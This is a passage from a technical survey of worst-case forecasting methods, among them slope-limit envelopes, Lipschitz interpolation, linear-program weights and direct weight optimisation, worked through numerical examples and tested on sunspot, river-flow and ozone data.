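To remedy this, Milanese and Novara first fit a model of any kind, such as a straight line or a neural network. They then subtract the model's values from the observations and apply the envelopes to the differences, assuming a limit on the slope of f minus the model. If that limit is 0.2, the slope of f can differ from the model's slope by at most 0.2, so the limit on the slope of f varies from place to place with the slope of the model.

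In the two-observation example, the line 1 + 0.5x passes through both points, so the residuals are zero. With a residual slope limit of 0.2, the function at x = 1 lies within 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of the line, which is between 1.1 and 1.9. The half-width falls from 0.7 to 0.4 only because the assumption is much stronger. It limits the function's slope to between 0.3 and 0.7, instead of between −1 and 1.

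The residual step does not always improve accuracy much. In the 2004 paper, Milanese and Novara modelled the temperature of an electric water heater from 3,000 measurements. A neural network alone had a root-mean-square error of 0.80 when simulating the last 1,000, and adding the residual correction reduced it to 0.70. *Set Membership Estimation of Nonlinear Regressions*, their earlier conference paper on the same heater, used different constants, and the error fell only from 0.798 to 0.789. Milanese and Novara regard a negligible correction as a sign that the first model was adequate. Even then, the residual step supplies error bounds for a model that would otherwise have none.

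### The sunspot test

Milanese and Novara applied the method to yearly sunspot numbers, fitting it to the 100 values from 1770 to 1869 and testing it on the 23 from 1870 to 1892. In the basic and refined versions, the regressor held the latest three values and a fourth entry for an unobserved disturbance, which they recorded as zero. They set ε to 0 and let the regressor error δ account for all the noise. They chose δ = 5 and γ = 5.5 by a procedure described in a later section.

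| One-year-ahead forecast | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Slope limit, basic version | 14.6 | 28 |
| Slope limit, refined version | 12.9 | 25 |
| Slope limit, local version | 13.8 | 27 |
| Neural network | 14.2 | 34 |
| Threshold autoregression | 16.1 | 44 |
| Bilinear model | 16.6 | 46 |
| Linear autoregression | 18.0 | 47 |

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a root-mean-square error of 15 from 23 forecasts has a sampling error of about 2, so the difference between the basic version and the neural network is too small to be meaningful. Milanese reports 16.2, with a largest error of 41, for a neural network on the same test, so the difference also depends on the network. The advantage over linear autoregression is more convincing, and all three slope-limit versions had smaller largest errors than any competitor. Milanese and Novara thought the refined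 version's gain too small to justify the extra computation.

These are realised errors, not guaranteed ones. The guaranteed error of the basic version is at least γδ, which is 5.5 × 5 = 27.5 with the chosen constants, almost as large as the biggest error that occurred, 28. It would usually be larger, because half the distance between the envelopes is added to γδ. If the nearest past regressor is 10 units away, the guaranteed error can be anything from 27.5 to 110. The series stays between 0 and 160, so forecasting 80 every year would never have given an error above 80. Milanese and Novara do not report the guaranteed widths for the test years.

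The 14.6 is also not evidence for or against choosing δ = 5. Any other value would have given the same result, because δ was the same for every year and so cancels out of the basic forecast.

The local version's guarantee probably failed, though it looks much tighter. Its limits for the residuals were a slope of 0.2 and a regressor error of 1. With these numbers, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.4 plus 0.2 for each unit of distance to the nearest past regressor. An error of 27 would require the nearest of nearly a hundred past regressors to be 133 units away, which is hardly possible in this series. The guarantee probably failed because the first model was the basic midpoint forecast, which exactly reproduces many of the observations it was built from. The residuals for those years are zero or close to it, which makes the remaining uncertainty look far smaller than it is.

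The method outperformed its competitors by a wider margin when forecasting eleven years ahead. In a simulation with normally distributed noise, it was somewhat less accurate than the correct statistical model.

### River flow and ozone

Milanese also applied the method to the daily flow of the Dora Baltea, a river in north-western Italy, using measurements from 1941 to 1977, with the first 13,000 days for fitting and about 300 days at the end for testing. The root-mean-square error one day ahead was 86.8 for the basic version, 85.1 for the local version and 86.5 for a neural network, so typical accuracy was practically the same. The largest error was 688 for the basic version, 731 for the local version and 861 for the network, which puts the basic version 20% below the network.

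The error bound was again very wide. The slope limit was 50 and the regressor error was 10, so the bound was at least 500, nearly six times the typical error, before adding an allowance for measurement noise of 30% of the flow. A bound this wide could still help someone planning for extreme floods, but would be of little use for everyday decisions.

*Nonlinear Set Membership Forecast of Urban Ozone Peaks* (Finzi, Milanese and colleagues, 2005) forecasts the next day's highest hourly ozone concentration in Brescia from the day's ozone, nitrogen dioxide and temperature readings and an estimate of the next day's maximum temperature. The aim was to warn the authorities of days when the concentration would exceed 130 µg/m³. In the summers of 2000 and 2001, the slope-limit method predicted 71% of these days, compared with 54% for a neural network and 67% for a neuro-fuzzy model, the best of the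 other methods. But 46% of its alarms were false, compared with 40% for the neural network.

The slope-limit method was much worse than its rivals at forecasting the actual concentration. Finzi and colleagues measured this with a skill score, the percentage by which a method reduces the sum of squared errors compared with assuming that tomorrow will be like today. The slope-limit method scored 5.8, while the three rivals that had a score got between 20 and 23. It had scored 27.4 on the 1999 data used to select the models, about the same as the others, so its accuracy fell more than theirs in new years.

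The alarms were based on the midpoint forecast, not the upper bound. An alarm based on the upper bound would never miss a day above the threshold if the assumed limits held, but it would probably produce far more false alarms. With a noise limit of 40 µg/m³, the upper bound for the next observation is always at least 40 µg/m³ above the midpoint, so the alarm would go off whenever the midpoint exceeded 90 µg/m³.

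### Lipschitz interpolation

Mathematicians and machine learning researchers use the same envelopes and call the method Lipschitz interpolation, after the mathematical term for a slope limit. In *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, Calliess (2017) generalises the method and calls the result "kinky inference".

One generalisation adds known limits on the function itself. For example, if f cannot be negative, the forecaster replaces L with zero wherever L is negative. In the two-observation example, the envelopes at x = −1.5 are −0.7 and 2.7, so the forecast is 1 ± 1.7. If negative values are impossible, the range runs from 0 to 2.7 and the forecast becomes 1.35 ± 1.35. Sunspot numbers cannot be negative, so adding this limit would tighten many of the bounds for quiet years.

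Calliess also allows functions that are infinitely steep at some points, such as the square root of x, whose slope grows without limit as x approaches zero. The difference between two square roots is still never more than the square root of the difference between the two inputs, so the envelope formula works if one replaces the distance with its square root. Calliess also proposes a way to estimate the slope limit from noisy data, which is part of choosing the constants.

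Control engineers like the method because it takes little computation and gives worst-case bounds. It needs only distances, additions and comparisons, which Calliess thinks even a simple embedded chip could handle. In *Set membership identification of nonlinear systems*, Novara and Milanese (2000) said that the tightest bounds required heavy computation in high dimensions, and offered wider bounds, based on neural networks, that required less. But a few years later they reported that a forecast from 10,000 observations took about 3 milliseconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of observations, so forecasters can save time by discarding the oldest data, although this can only widen the bounds.

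Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, show that as data accumulate, the midpoint forecast converges to the true function everywhere in the region of possible regressors, provided the slope limit is not too small. They assume that the noise values are independent and bounded, that noise values near both bounds keep occurring, and that the data cover the whole region ever more densely.

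The envelopes converge to the true function only if the noise limit is exactly right. In one illustration, the noise lies between −0.5 and 0.5 but the assumed limit is 0.7, so the half-width cannot fall below the excess of 0.2, however many observations arrive. A limit that is too small can make the bounds wrong.

### More inputs

The method loses precision quickly as the number of inputs grows, because the half-width depends on the distance to past regressors. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, and every possible regressor must have a past one within 0.05 of it in each input. This takes 10 observations with one input, 10,000 with four, and 10 billion with ten.

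Milanese and Novara cite this "curse of dimensionality" as a weakness of models that add up fixed functions, such as polynomials, because the number of terms needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Their own method doesn't use such a sum, but the number of observations it needs also grows exponentially.

Huang and colleagues give a rate for the decline in error. For N randomly placed observations, k inputs and a function with a slope limit, the expected largest error over the whole region shrinks at least as fast as

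(log N / N)^(1/(k + η))

The number η is 1 for uniform noise and higher when noise values near the limits are rarer. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error under uniform noise takes 4 times as many observations with one input, 32 times as many with four, and 2,048 times as many with ten inputs.

For normal noise, the best possible rate has k + 2 in place of k + η. With enough data, Lipschitz interpolation should therefore have lower error than methods that average out the noise, such as Gaussian process regression, if η is below 2, and higher error if η is above 2. This is because Lipschitz interpolation relies on observations with noise near its limit, which bound the function tightly from one side, and these must occur often enough. The difference matters less when there are many inputs, because k dominates both rates.

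Inputs measured in different units can also make the bounds wider. A distance that combines degrees with micrograms is meaningless until the forecaster rescales the inputs. Milanese and Novara estimate the largest slope in each input separately and choose a scaling that allows for all of them at once. With n inputs, however, this scaling lets a change in a single input move the function √n times as much as that input's slope limit permits, or twice as much with four inputs. Calliess's version works with any measure of distance, so one could instead multiply the change in each input by its slope limit and add the results. The bounds would never be wider than with Milanese and Novara's scaling, and would often be narrower.

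Adding another past value to the regressor never reduces the distances between regressors, so with the same slope and noise limits it widens the bound or leaves it unchanged. The extra value tightens the bound only if it explains enough of the variation to justify a lower noise or slope limit.

Forecasting a time series often takes less data than these figures suggest, because the series rarely covers the whole space of possible regressors. A series that changes gradually, for example, never produces a very high value right after a very low one. Huang and colleagues prove that when past outputs serve as inputs, the expected error at the next regressor tends to zero even if the data cover the space unevenly, though they give no general rate for this case. Their proof requires independent bounded noise, a bounded function and a large enough slope limit. When the series enters a new range of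 values, as in a record flood, the nearest past regressor is far away and the bound is widest.

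## Choosing weights on past data to minimise a worst-case bound

The slope-limit forecasts above do not extend trends. If the function is roughly linear near the current regressor, a weighted sum of past observations that follows the local trend may forecast better. In *Short-term prediction of Time Series based on bounding techniques*, Cadahía and Bravo (2021) choose the weights to minimise a bound on the forecast error.

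### How the unknown parameters cancel

Let w be the current regressor and y the next observation. The past regressors are w₁ to w_N, and yᵢ is the observation that followed wᵢ. Around w, the forecaster assumes a local model:

y = r(w)·θ + e

Here r(w) is a list of n numbers computed from the regressor, θ is a list of n unknown coefficients, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a local straight line in one input x, r(x) = (1, x). The error e is the fresh noise. The coefficients may differ from one forecast point to the next.

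The approximation error of a past observation is the gap between its value and what this local model gives at its regressor:

eᵢ = yᵢ − r(wᵢ)·θ

It combines the noise in yᵢ with the misfit of the local model at wᵢ. The forecaster cannot calculate it, because θ is unknown.

The forecast is λ₁y₁ + … + λ_N y_N, where the λs are the weights. Replacing each yᵢ by r(wᵢ)·θ + eᵢ gives

forecast = (λ₁r(w₁) + … + λ_N r(w_N))·θ + (λ₁e₁ + … + λ_N e_N)

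Now suppose that the weighted past regressors reproduce the current one:

λ₁r(w₁) + … + λ_N r(w_N) = r(w)

Then the forecast equals r(w)·θ plus the weighted approximation errors. Subtracting it from y removes θ altogether:

y − forecast = e − (λ₁e₁ + … + λ_N e_N)

This is exact for any θ, so the forecaster never has to estimate the coefficients.

In the earlier series 2, 3.6, 4, 5, each value is a times the one before plus noise of at most 1. The past regressors are 2, 3.6 and 4, and the current one is 5. The weights (0, 0, 1.25) reproduce the current regressor, since 1.25 × 4 = 5, and the forecast is 1.25 × 5 = 6.25. If a is 1.3, the approximation error in the step from 4 to 5 is 5 − 5.2 = −0.2. The forecast error before any fresh noise is then −1.25 × (−0.2) = 0.25, which matches the direct calculation 1.3 × 5 − 6.25 = 0.25.

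With the weights (0, 0, 1), the forecast would be 5, and the error would contain an extra term (5 − 4)a. Since a has no limit set in advance, the error would be unbounded. The reproduction conditions are therefore necessary whenever the coefficients can take any value.

### From the identity to a bound

Cadahía and Bravo assume that the fresh noise is at most ε in size, and that each approximation error is at most

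bᵢ = ε + c‖wᵢ − w‖

The constant c limits how fast the function can depart from the local model as the distance from the forecast point grows. The weighted errors add up to the largest total when each is at its limit and has the least favourable sign, so

|y − forecast| ≤ |λ₁|b₁ + … + |λ_N|b_N + ε

Leaving out the final ε gives a bound on the error measured against the function value. Both bounds hold only if ε and c are large enough.

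If the local model is a constant, c is the slope limit from the previous section, and the weights only have to sum to 1. The bound is smallest when all the weight is on the nearest past regressor. The forecast then repeats the observation at that regressor, and its bound on the function value is the data-independent one from the previous section.

A local line adds a condition on the weights for each input. The weights still sum to 1, so their absolute values sum to at least 1, and to exactly 1 only if none is negative. The weights can all be non-negative only if the current regressor is a weighted average of past ones. Extrapolation needs negative weights, which increase the bound. In the earlier example of a straight line observed at w = 1 and w = 3, the weights for a forecast at w = 5 are −1 and 2. Their absolute values sum to 3, which gives the ±3 found earlier.

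### The linear program

The forecaster wants the weights with the smallest bound among those that satisfy the reproduction conditions. Absolute values are not linear, but the standard remedy is to write each weight as λᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ and vᵢ both at least zero. The problem becomes

minimise b₁(u₁ + v₁) + … + b_N(u_N + v_N)

subject to (u₁ − v₁)r(w₁) + … + (u_N − v_N)r(w_N) = r(w)

Having both uᵢ and vᵢ above zero would increase the total, so at the minimum uᵢ + vᵢ equals |λᵢ|. The problem is a linear program with 2N variables and n equations.

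In the four-value example the model is exact, so c is 0 and every bᵢ is 1. The program minimises |λ₁| + |λ₂| + |λ₃| subject to 2λ₁ + 3.6λ₂ + 4λ₃ = 5. Putting all the weight on the largest regressor, 4, meets this constraint with the least total weight, so the solution is (0, 0, 1.25). This is the last-step rule from earlier, and its error is at most 1.25 against the function value and 2.25 against the next observation.

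The weights depend on c and ε only through their ratio. If the forecaster doubles both, the weights and the forecast stay the same and the bound doubles.

### Why few weights are non-zero

Cadahía and Bravo point out that most of the optimal weights are zero. With n reproduction conditions, there is always an optimal solution with at most n non-zero weights. If a solution has more than n, it has more non-zero weights than equations, so the forecaster can shift weight among those observations, in either of two opposite directions, without violating any equation. The bound changes at a constant rate until a weight reaches zero, so at least one direction does not increase it. Moving in that direction eventually brings a weight to zero, and repeating this step leaves at most n non-zero weights.

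The test on airline passenger numbers uses the previous twelve monthly values as the regressor. The optimal forecast for any month therefore needs at most twelve of the about ninety usable past observations. This is the same fact as Tempo's result, mentioned earlier, that n observations are enough for a globally optimal forecast when the model has no misfit.

The observations with non-zero weights need not be the nearest ones. Suppose the past regressors are x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the forecast is for x = 5, the local model is a line, and the noise limit is 1. Two non-zero weights are enough to minimise the bound. For the misfit limits below, the best pair includes x = 4, but the other observation depends on how the misfit grows.

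| Partner of x = 4 | Weight on x = 4 | Weight on partner | Bound if misfit ≤ 0.5 × distance | Bound if misfit ≤ distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 9 |
| x = 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| x = 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 3 | 8.33 |
| x = 0 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 2.75 | 9 |

When the misfit limit is proportional to distance, the farthest observation is the best partner however large c is, because a distant partner gets so little weight that its larger misfit matters less. When the limit grows with the square of the distance, as it does for a function with limited curvature, the best partner is at x = 2. The square seems more natural for local lines, since a smooth curve departs from its tangent very slowly at first and then faster and faster.

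Solutions with few weights also make the forecast jump. In the four-value example, if the forecaster trusts the last observation less and raises that observation's limit from 1 to 1.1, the weights stay the same and the bound rises by 1.25 × 0.1, to 1.375. At a limit of about 1.11, the step from 3.6 to 4 becomes equally good, and above that limit it takes all the weight. The forecast then drops from 6.25 to 5.56, although no observed value has changed.

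### What the bound measures

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and the dual of this one explains what the minimised bound means. Take any weights that satisfy the reproduction conditions, and any coefficients θ for which r(wᵢ)·θ is between −bᵢ and bᵢ at every past regressor. Then

r(w)·θ = λ₁r(w₁)·θ + … + λ_N r(w_N)·θ ≤ |λ₁|b₁ + … + |λ_N|b_N

So for every such θ, the value at the forecast point is at most the bound from any such weights. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest bound equals the largest value of r(w)·θ, and we call this number B.

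The coefficients in the dual problem are those that would fit the data if every observed output had been zero. With those outputs, the function value at the forecast point could be B or −B, so no forecast could guarantee an error below B. The weighted forecast guarantees an error of at most B for any outputs, so it minimises the worst case over all outputs that could have occurred. Tempo calls B the radius of information. In the four-value example, the dual is the earlier calculation with every output set to zero, which gave 1.25.

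In the dual, an observation can have a non-zero weight only if its constraint is binding, and the weight's size is the rate at which B grows when the forecaster relaxes that constraint. This is why raising the last observation's limit by 0.1 added 0.125 to the bound, while raising the other two limits would add nothing.

This account assumes each approximation error can take any value within its limit, whatever the others are. If the real function makes the errors depend on each other, B may be larger than the true worst case. For example, two observations with the same regressor values must have the same approximation error, though their noise may differ.

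Ettehad and Foucart (2020), in *Instances of Computational Optimal Recovery*, prove a more general version. They assume that the unknown function is within a fixed distance of some function in a chosen family, such as polynomials up to a given degree, and that the measurement errors are bounded. The optimal weights minimise a misfit term plus a noise term, while reproducing every member of the family exactly. The noise term is the sum of the absolute weights if each measurement error has its own limit, or the square root of the sum of squared weights if only the sum of squared errors has a limit. No other rule, even one that is not a weighted sum, has a smaller worst-case error over all possible data.

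The computationally demanding step takes place once, before any outputs arrive. That helps when the measurement points and the target stay fixed, as with a permanent set of sensors. It helps less with time series, because the current regressor changes at every step and the weights change with it. The method still saves some computation, because each step needs one linear program instead of the two needed for the feasible range.

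### What the observed outputs add

The optimal forecast for the four-value series, 6.25, is below the feasible range of 6.5 to 6.944, so it must be too low if the assumptions hold. Its error bound of ±1.25 is still valid, because the interval from 5 to 7.5 contains the whole feasible range.

Any other weights that satisfy the reproduction condition also give a valid range. Here are the three possibilities that use a single observation:

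| Observation used | Weight | Forecast | Bound | Range for the function value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3.6 | 2.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 to 11.5 |
| 3.6 to 4 | 1.389 | 5.556 | 1.389 | 4.167 to 6.944 |
| 4 to 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5 to 7.5 |

If the noise limit holds, all three ranges contain the function value, so it must lie where they overlap, between 6.5 and 6.944 (the feasible range). The step from 2 to 3.6 sets the lower end and has the widest range in the table. A forecaster who minimises the bound discards that observation before looking at its output.

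This works in general, by duality. The upper end of the feasible range is the smallest value of forecast plus bound over all weights that satisfy the reproduction conditions, and the lower end is the largest value of forecast minus bound. Ettehad and Foucart use this kind of duality to calculate the best estimate for the observed outputs. Choosing the weights before seeing the outputs gives the data-independent bound, while choosing them afterwards, once for each end, gives the data-dependent range.

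A data-independent bound also cannot show when the assumptions fail. With a noise limit of 0.88, no value of a fits the four-value series, so the two linear programs for the feasible range have no solution. But the program for the weights would still return a forecast of 6.25 and a bound of 1.1.

The data-independent bound, however, requires the limits to hold only for observations with non-zero weights, and for the fresh noise if the target is the next observation. Suppose a is really 1.1. The noise in the step from 2 to 3.6 is then 1.4, which breaks the limit of 1, while the noise in the step from 4 to 5 is 0.6, which is within it. The true function value is 5.5. The feasible range of 6.5 to 6.944 excludes this value, and the midpoint is off by 1.222, more than five times its supposed maximum of 0.222. The weighted forecast's bound still holds because 5.5 is between 5 and 7.5. One observation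 that breaks the limit can make the feasible range wrong, but it affects the weighted forecast only in proportion to its weight, which is usually zero.

Both ranges are therefore worth calculating. If the feasible range is much narrower than the data-independent one, it makes sense to check the observations that set its ends.

### Interval predictors with a limit for each observation

Earlier bounded-error methods applied one error limit to all measurements. *Robust predictor for nonlinear systems based on bounding-error methods* (Bravo, Alamo and colleagues, 2014) uses a reliability index to give each measurement its own limit, so a suspected outlier can stay in the data with a larger one. The interval has an explicit formula, which keeps the computation light, and its midpoint solves a least-squares problem with an added penalty term.

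*A General Framework for Predictors Based on Bounding Techniques and Local Approximation* (Bravo, Alamo and colleagues, 2017) then brought earlier methods of this kind into one framework, analysed its general properties and proposed new predictors based on it. The forecaster stores past inputs and outputs in a database. To make a forecast, the forecaster retrieves the data near the point of interest, calculates an interval that bounds the output and uses the midpoint as the forecast. Bravo and colleagues interpret the interval's width as a measure of how much information about the system is available at that point. This interpretation is useful, but the width also depends on the assumed limits, so a narrow interval may just reflect optimistic limits.

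Some of the same researchers later developed a method that needs neither an error limit nor a noise distribution. *Predictor Intervalar basado en hiperplano soporte*, by Bravo, Vasallo and colleagues, fits one plane below the stored observations and another above them, and forecasts halfway between the two. A tuning parameter sets how strictly the planes must enclose the data. The method assumes that future data will occupy much the same region as past data. The researchers check this by counting how many left-out observations fall inside the intervals, which gives evidence about past performance but not a worst-case guarantee.

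The reproduction conditions also appear in methods without a worst-case guarantee. In *Probabilistic interval predictor based on dissimilarity functions*, Carnerero, Ramirez and Alamo (2020) impose the same conditions but minimise a mixture of squared and absolute weights, and their intervals are meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Without the absolute weights, their forecast is the ordinary least-squares forecast. They solve the problem through its dual, which has one variable per condition instead of one per observation. The same approach reduces computation in the linear program above when there are thousands of observations and only a few coefficients.

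### Jones's bounds for a finite sample

Lee Jones, a mathematician at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, combined worst-case misfit with random noise. Jones, in *Optimal Local Statistical Learning of Functions*, assumes that the noise has mean zero and a variance of at most σ², and that the local model's misfit at wᵢ is at most mᵢ. For independent noise and distinct regressors, the best weights satisfy the same reproduction conditions and minimise

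σ²(λ₁² + … + λ_N²) + (|λ₁|m₁ + … + |λ_N|m_N)²

The minimum is a bound on the mean squared error at the forecast point, and no other weighted sum can guarantee a smaller bound under these assumptions. The bound holds for the given finite sample and doesn't rely on asymptotic arguments. Jones credits Jerome Sacks and Donald Ylvisaker with an earlier version for linear models.

The misfit term is the square of an absolute-weight bound, but the noise term shrinks when the forecaster averages many observations, as in the earlier example of a hundred readings. Jones's bound gives a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average squared error over repeated noise. The squared error of a single forecast can be much larger than the bound.

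Jones applied the method to vans that estimate road roughness with lasers. Engineers had calibrated a van at six sites where they also measured the true roughness by a slower manual procedure, with a standard deviation of at most 0.03. Highway contractors' pay depends on the roughness figures, which can be challenged legally, so the engineers wanted an error bound that followed from stated assumptions. Jones allowed the relation between the van's reading and the true roughness to curve, with a second derivative of up to 2. Near the range covered by the six sites, about 0.8 to 1.7, the bound was almost as small as if the relation had been exactly linear. Ordinary least-squares weights gave a larger bound when the same curvature was allowed.

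Jones also shows when dropping the reproduction conditions lowers the worst-case error. Suppose the function is a line whose slope is known to be between −1 and 1, and the forecaster wants its value at x = 0 from observations at x = 0.5 and x = 1, each with a noise variance of 1/4. The reproducing weights are 2 and −1, and they give a mean squared error of (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25. Using the observation at 0.5 as the forecast adds a bias of at most 0.5, so the mean squared error is at most 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The reproduction conditions remove the effect of the slope entirely, but if the slope is known to be small enough, this adds more error from noise than it removes from bias.

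In a stock-price example, Jones forecast one stock's growth from six characteristics of 83 similar stocks, and assumed limits on how far a stock's growth could differ from the market's. Without those limits, the bound on the mean squared error was 1.09 to 2.55 times as large, depending on how strict the limits were and whether the forecast covered three months, six months or a year.

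## Minimising worst-case mean squared error

Jones's bound limits how far the function can depart from a local model but treats the noise as random, with a known limit on its variance. Roll, Nazin and Ljung (2005), in *Non-Linear System Identification via Direct Weight Optimization*, use the same assumptions to forecast nonlinear systems. In direct weight optimisation, the forecaster directly optimises the weights instead of deriving them by fitting a local model or picking a kernel (a formula that sets weights by distance). Roll (2003), in *Local and Piecewise Affine Approaches to System Identification*, gives most of the proofs.

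### Bias and variance

With a single input x, measured from the forecast point, the forecaster wants to estimate f(0). The slope of f can change by at most L per unit of x. This assumption is weaker than a limit on the slope in one respect, because it allows f to be arbitrarily steep.

The local model is the tangent line at 0. At a distance t from 0, the function's slope differs from the tangent's by at most Lt. Adding up these differences from 0 to xᵢ shows that the function departs from the tangent by at most Lxᵢ²/2. We call this departure the misfit, qᵢ.

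The estimate is λ₁y₁ + … + λ_N y_N. Since f(0) and the slope at 0 can take any value, the weights must again satisfy the reproduction conditions, which here mean that the weights sum to 1 and the products λᵢxᵢ sum to 0. The tangent then cancels, leaving

estimate − f(0) = (λ₁q₁ + … + λ_N q_N) + (λ₁d₁ + … + λ_N d_N)

where dᵢ is the noise in yᵢ. The misfit sum is the bias. It would be the same if nature drew new noise at the same regressors, while the noise sum would change from draw to draw and average zero.

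To get the mean squared error, square the right-hand side and average over the noise. The product of the two sums averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. If the noise values are independent with variance σ², the square of the noise sum averages σ² times the sum of squared weights. Replacing each misfit by its limit, with the least favourable sign, gives

mean squared error ≤ (L/2)²(|λ₁|x₁² + … + |λ_N|x_N²)² + σ²(λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

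This is the square of a worst-case bias plus a variance. It holds for every function that satisfies the limit L, provided that σ² is right and the noise is independent of the regressors. The noise need not be normal, or even bounded.

### The quadratic program

The forecaster chooses the weights that minimise this bound. As in the linear program for purely deterministic errors, the absolute values need a small trick. Roll introduces an extra variable sᵢ for each weight and solves

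minimise (L/2)²(s₁x₁² + … + s_N x_N²)² + σ²(s₁² + … + s_N²)

subject to sᵢ ≥ λᵢ, sᵢ ≥ −λᵢ and the reproduction conditions.

If some sᵢ were larger than |λᵢ|, reducing it to |λᵢ| would lower the objective without violating any constraint. So sᵢ equals |λᵢ| at the minimum, and the program has the same solution as the original problem. The objective is a convex quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a convex quadratic program. Any local minimum is therefore global, and standard software finds it quickly.

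Dividing the objective by σ² shows that the weights depend only on the ratio L/σ. With several inputs, the squared distance to the forecast point replaces xᵢ², and each input adds one reproduction condition.

### Four observations

Suppose the observations are at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the noise variance is 1. The data are symmetric, so the best weights are too. Let each inner point have weight a and each outer point weight b, with 2a + 2b = 1. If neither is negative, the worst-case bias is L(a + 4b) and the variance is 2a² + 2b². Substituting a = ½ − b and setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives

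b = (2 − 3L²) / (8 + 18L²)

as long as this is not negative. Otherwise b is zero.

| L | Weight at ±1 | Weight at ±2 | Worst-case bias | Variance | Bound on mean squared error | Distance at which weights reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.284 | 0.216 | 0.229 | 0.255 | 0.307 | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.73 |

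When L = 0, the function is a straight line, and Roll proves that the estimate is then the ordinary least-squares estimate for any data set. As L grows, the forecaster gives more weight to the inner points and accepts more variance to keep the bias down. At L = 1, equal weights would have a variance of only 0.25, but their bias could be 1.25, so the bound would be 1.81 instead of 0.75.

Averaging reduces the effect of the noise here, so the outer points keep some weight until L reaches about 0.82. If the noise were merely bounded, the linear program of the previous section would use only the two inner points for any L above zero.

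### Why distant observations drop out

Suppose L = 1 and all the weight is on the inner points. Moving a tiny amount t from each inner point to the outer point on the same side lowers the variance by about 2t, because the estimate averages over more observations. But the worst-case bias rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 3t, so its square rises by about 3t. The move therefore increases the bound, and the outer points keep zero weight. For other values of L, the squared bias rises by about 3L²t, so the move lowers the bound only if 3L² is less than 2.

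The absolute values make some weights exactly zero, rather than just small. Even a tiny weight on an observation, positive or negative, raises the bias limit in proportion to the squared distance, while its own contribution to the variance is negligible because it depends on the weight squared. An observation therefore gets weight only if the resulting reduction in the other weights lowers the worst-case error by more than the added bias raises it, which doesn't happen beyond some distance.

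Roll proves that for symmetric data the positive weights lie on a parabola, λᵢ = p − gxᵢ², and that the weights are zero wherever the parabola is negative. In the example at L = 1, the parabola is 0.75 − 0.25x², which crosses zero at x = √3, or about 1.73. When the noise variance is 1, the peak p equals the minimised bound, here 0.75.

When the data are asymmetric, a sloping line replaces the constant p, and some weights can be negative. *A General Direct Weight Optimization Framework for Nonlinear System Identification* (Roll, Nazin and Ljung, 2005) extends the result to other local models and misfit limits. Distant observations still get zero weight if the misfit limit grows fast enough with distance.

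In most local methods, the user has to choose a bandwidth, the distance beyond which the method ignores data. Here the quadratic program sets it. If someone adds an observation at x = 3 to the example with L = 1, it gets zero weight and the other weights do not change. Observations closer to the forecast point would share the weight and reduce the cutoff. For N equally spaced points over an interval of length 1, Roll shows that at an interior forecast point the cutoff approaches

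(15σ² / (L²N))^(1/5)

as N grows. With 32 times as many observations the cutoff is half as large, but 16 times as many observations lie within it. The weights also converge to those of the Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola that statisticians had already found to be optimal for large samples.

Because distant observations get zero weight, the forecaster can also save computation by leaving them out, solving a much smaller program, and then checking that each omitted observation would have had zero weight. The forecaster still has to supply L/σ, so the method replaces the choice of a bandwidth with an assumption about the function and the noise. That assumption is easier to argue about than a bandwidth, but no easier to verify.

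### When the bound is exact

If all the weights are non-negative, the bound is the exact worst-case mean squared error of the estimate, and the function f(x) = Lx²/2 attains it. In the example with L = 1, this function equals 0.5 at both inner points and 0 at the forecast point, so the bias is 0.5.

Negative weights can make the bound very loose. Suppose the only observations are at x = 1 and x = 2 and the forecaster wants f(0). The reproduction conditions force the weights to be 2 and −1, and the formula limits the bias to (L/2)(2·1 + 1·4) = 3L. To reach this bias, the function would have to be L/2 above its tangent at 0 when x = 1 and 2L below that tangent when x = 2, which is impossible if its slope changes by at most L per unit. The largest possible bias is L. With L and σ both equal to 1, the bound on the mean squared error is 9 + 5 = 14, while the true worst case is 1 + 5 = 6.

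Because of this looseness, minimising the bound does not always minimise the true worst case, even when the chosen weights are all positive and their bound is exact. If L is 2 in the four-point example, the quadratic program puts 0.5 on each inner point, for a bound of 1.5. Weights of about 0.545 on each inner point and −0.045 on each outer point have a lower true worst case, 1.456. The quadratic program does not select them because its bound overstates the bias that negative weights can cause.

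Roll also minimised the exact worst case numerically, with 50 randomly placed observations and L/σ = 5:

| Forecast point | Minimised bound | True worst case of those weights | Smallest achievable by any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the data | 0.1233 | 0.1233 | 0.1208 |
| Edge of the data | 0.8265 | 0.7659 | 0.7198 |

The quadratic program's weights are 2% worse than the best possible in the middle and 6% worse at the edge. Roll's preliminary experiments suggest that these gaps are typical. With this many observations, the simpler calculation seems good enough. With only a few observations on one side of the forecast point, for example when a series reaches a record high, the bound can be far too large, though it still holds under its assumptions.

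### Earlier minimax weights

Minimising this kind of worst case predates direct weight optimisation by about three decades. Legostaeva and Širyaev (1971), in *Minimax weights in a trend detection problem for a stochastic process*, considered a trend recorded continuously in white noise. They assumed that the trend was a polynomial of degree n plus a remainder of at most M|t|ⁿ⁺¹, and looked for the weights with the smallest worst-case mean squared error at t = 0. They gave conditions that the best weights must satisfy and solved the cases n = 0 and n = 1. The case n = 1 corresponds to the local line above, with M = L/2.

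Sacks and Ylvisaker (1978), in *Linear Estimation for Approximately Linear Models*, treated a finite set of observations, each the sum of a linear model's value, a misfit of at most Mᵢ, and random noise. They found the best weights by solving a set of nonlinear equations that generalise the usual least-squares equations. The resulting estimate is sometimes, but not generally, the least-squares estimate.

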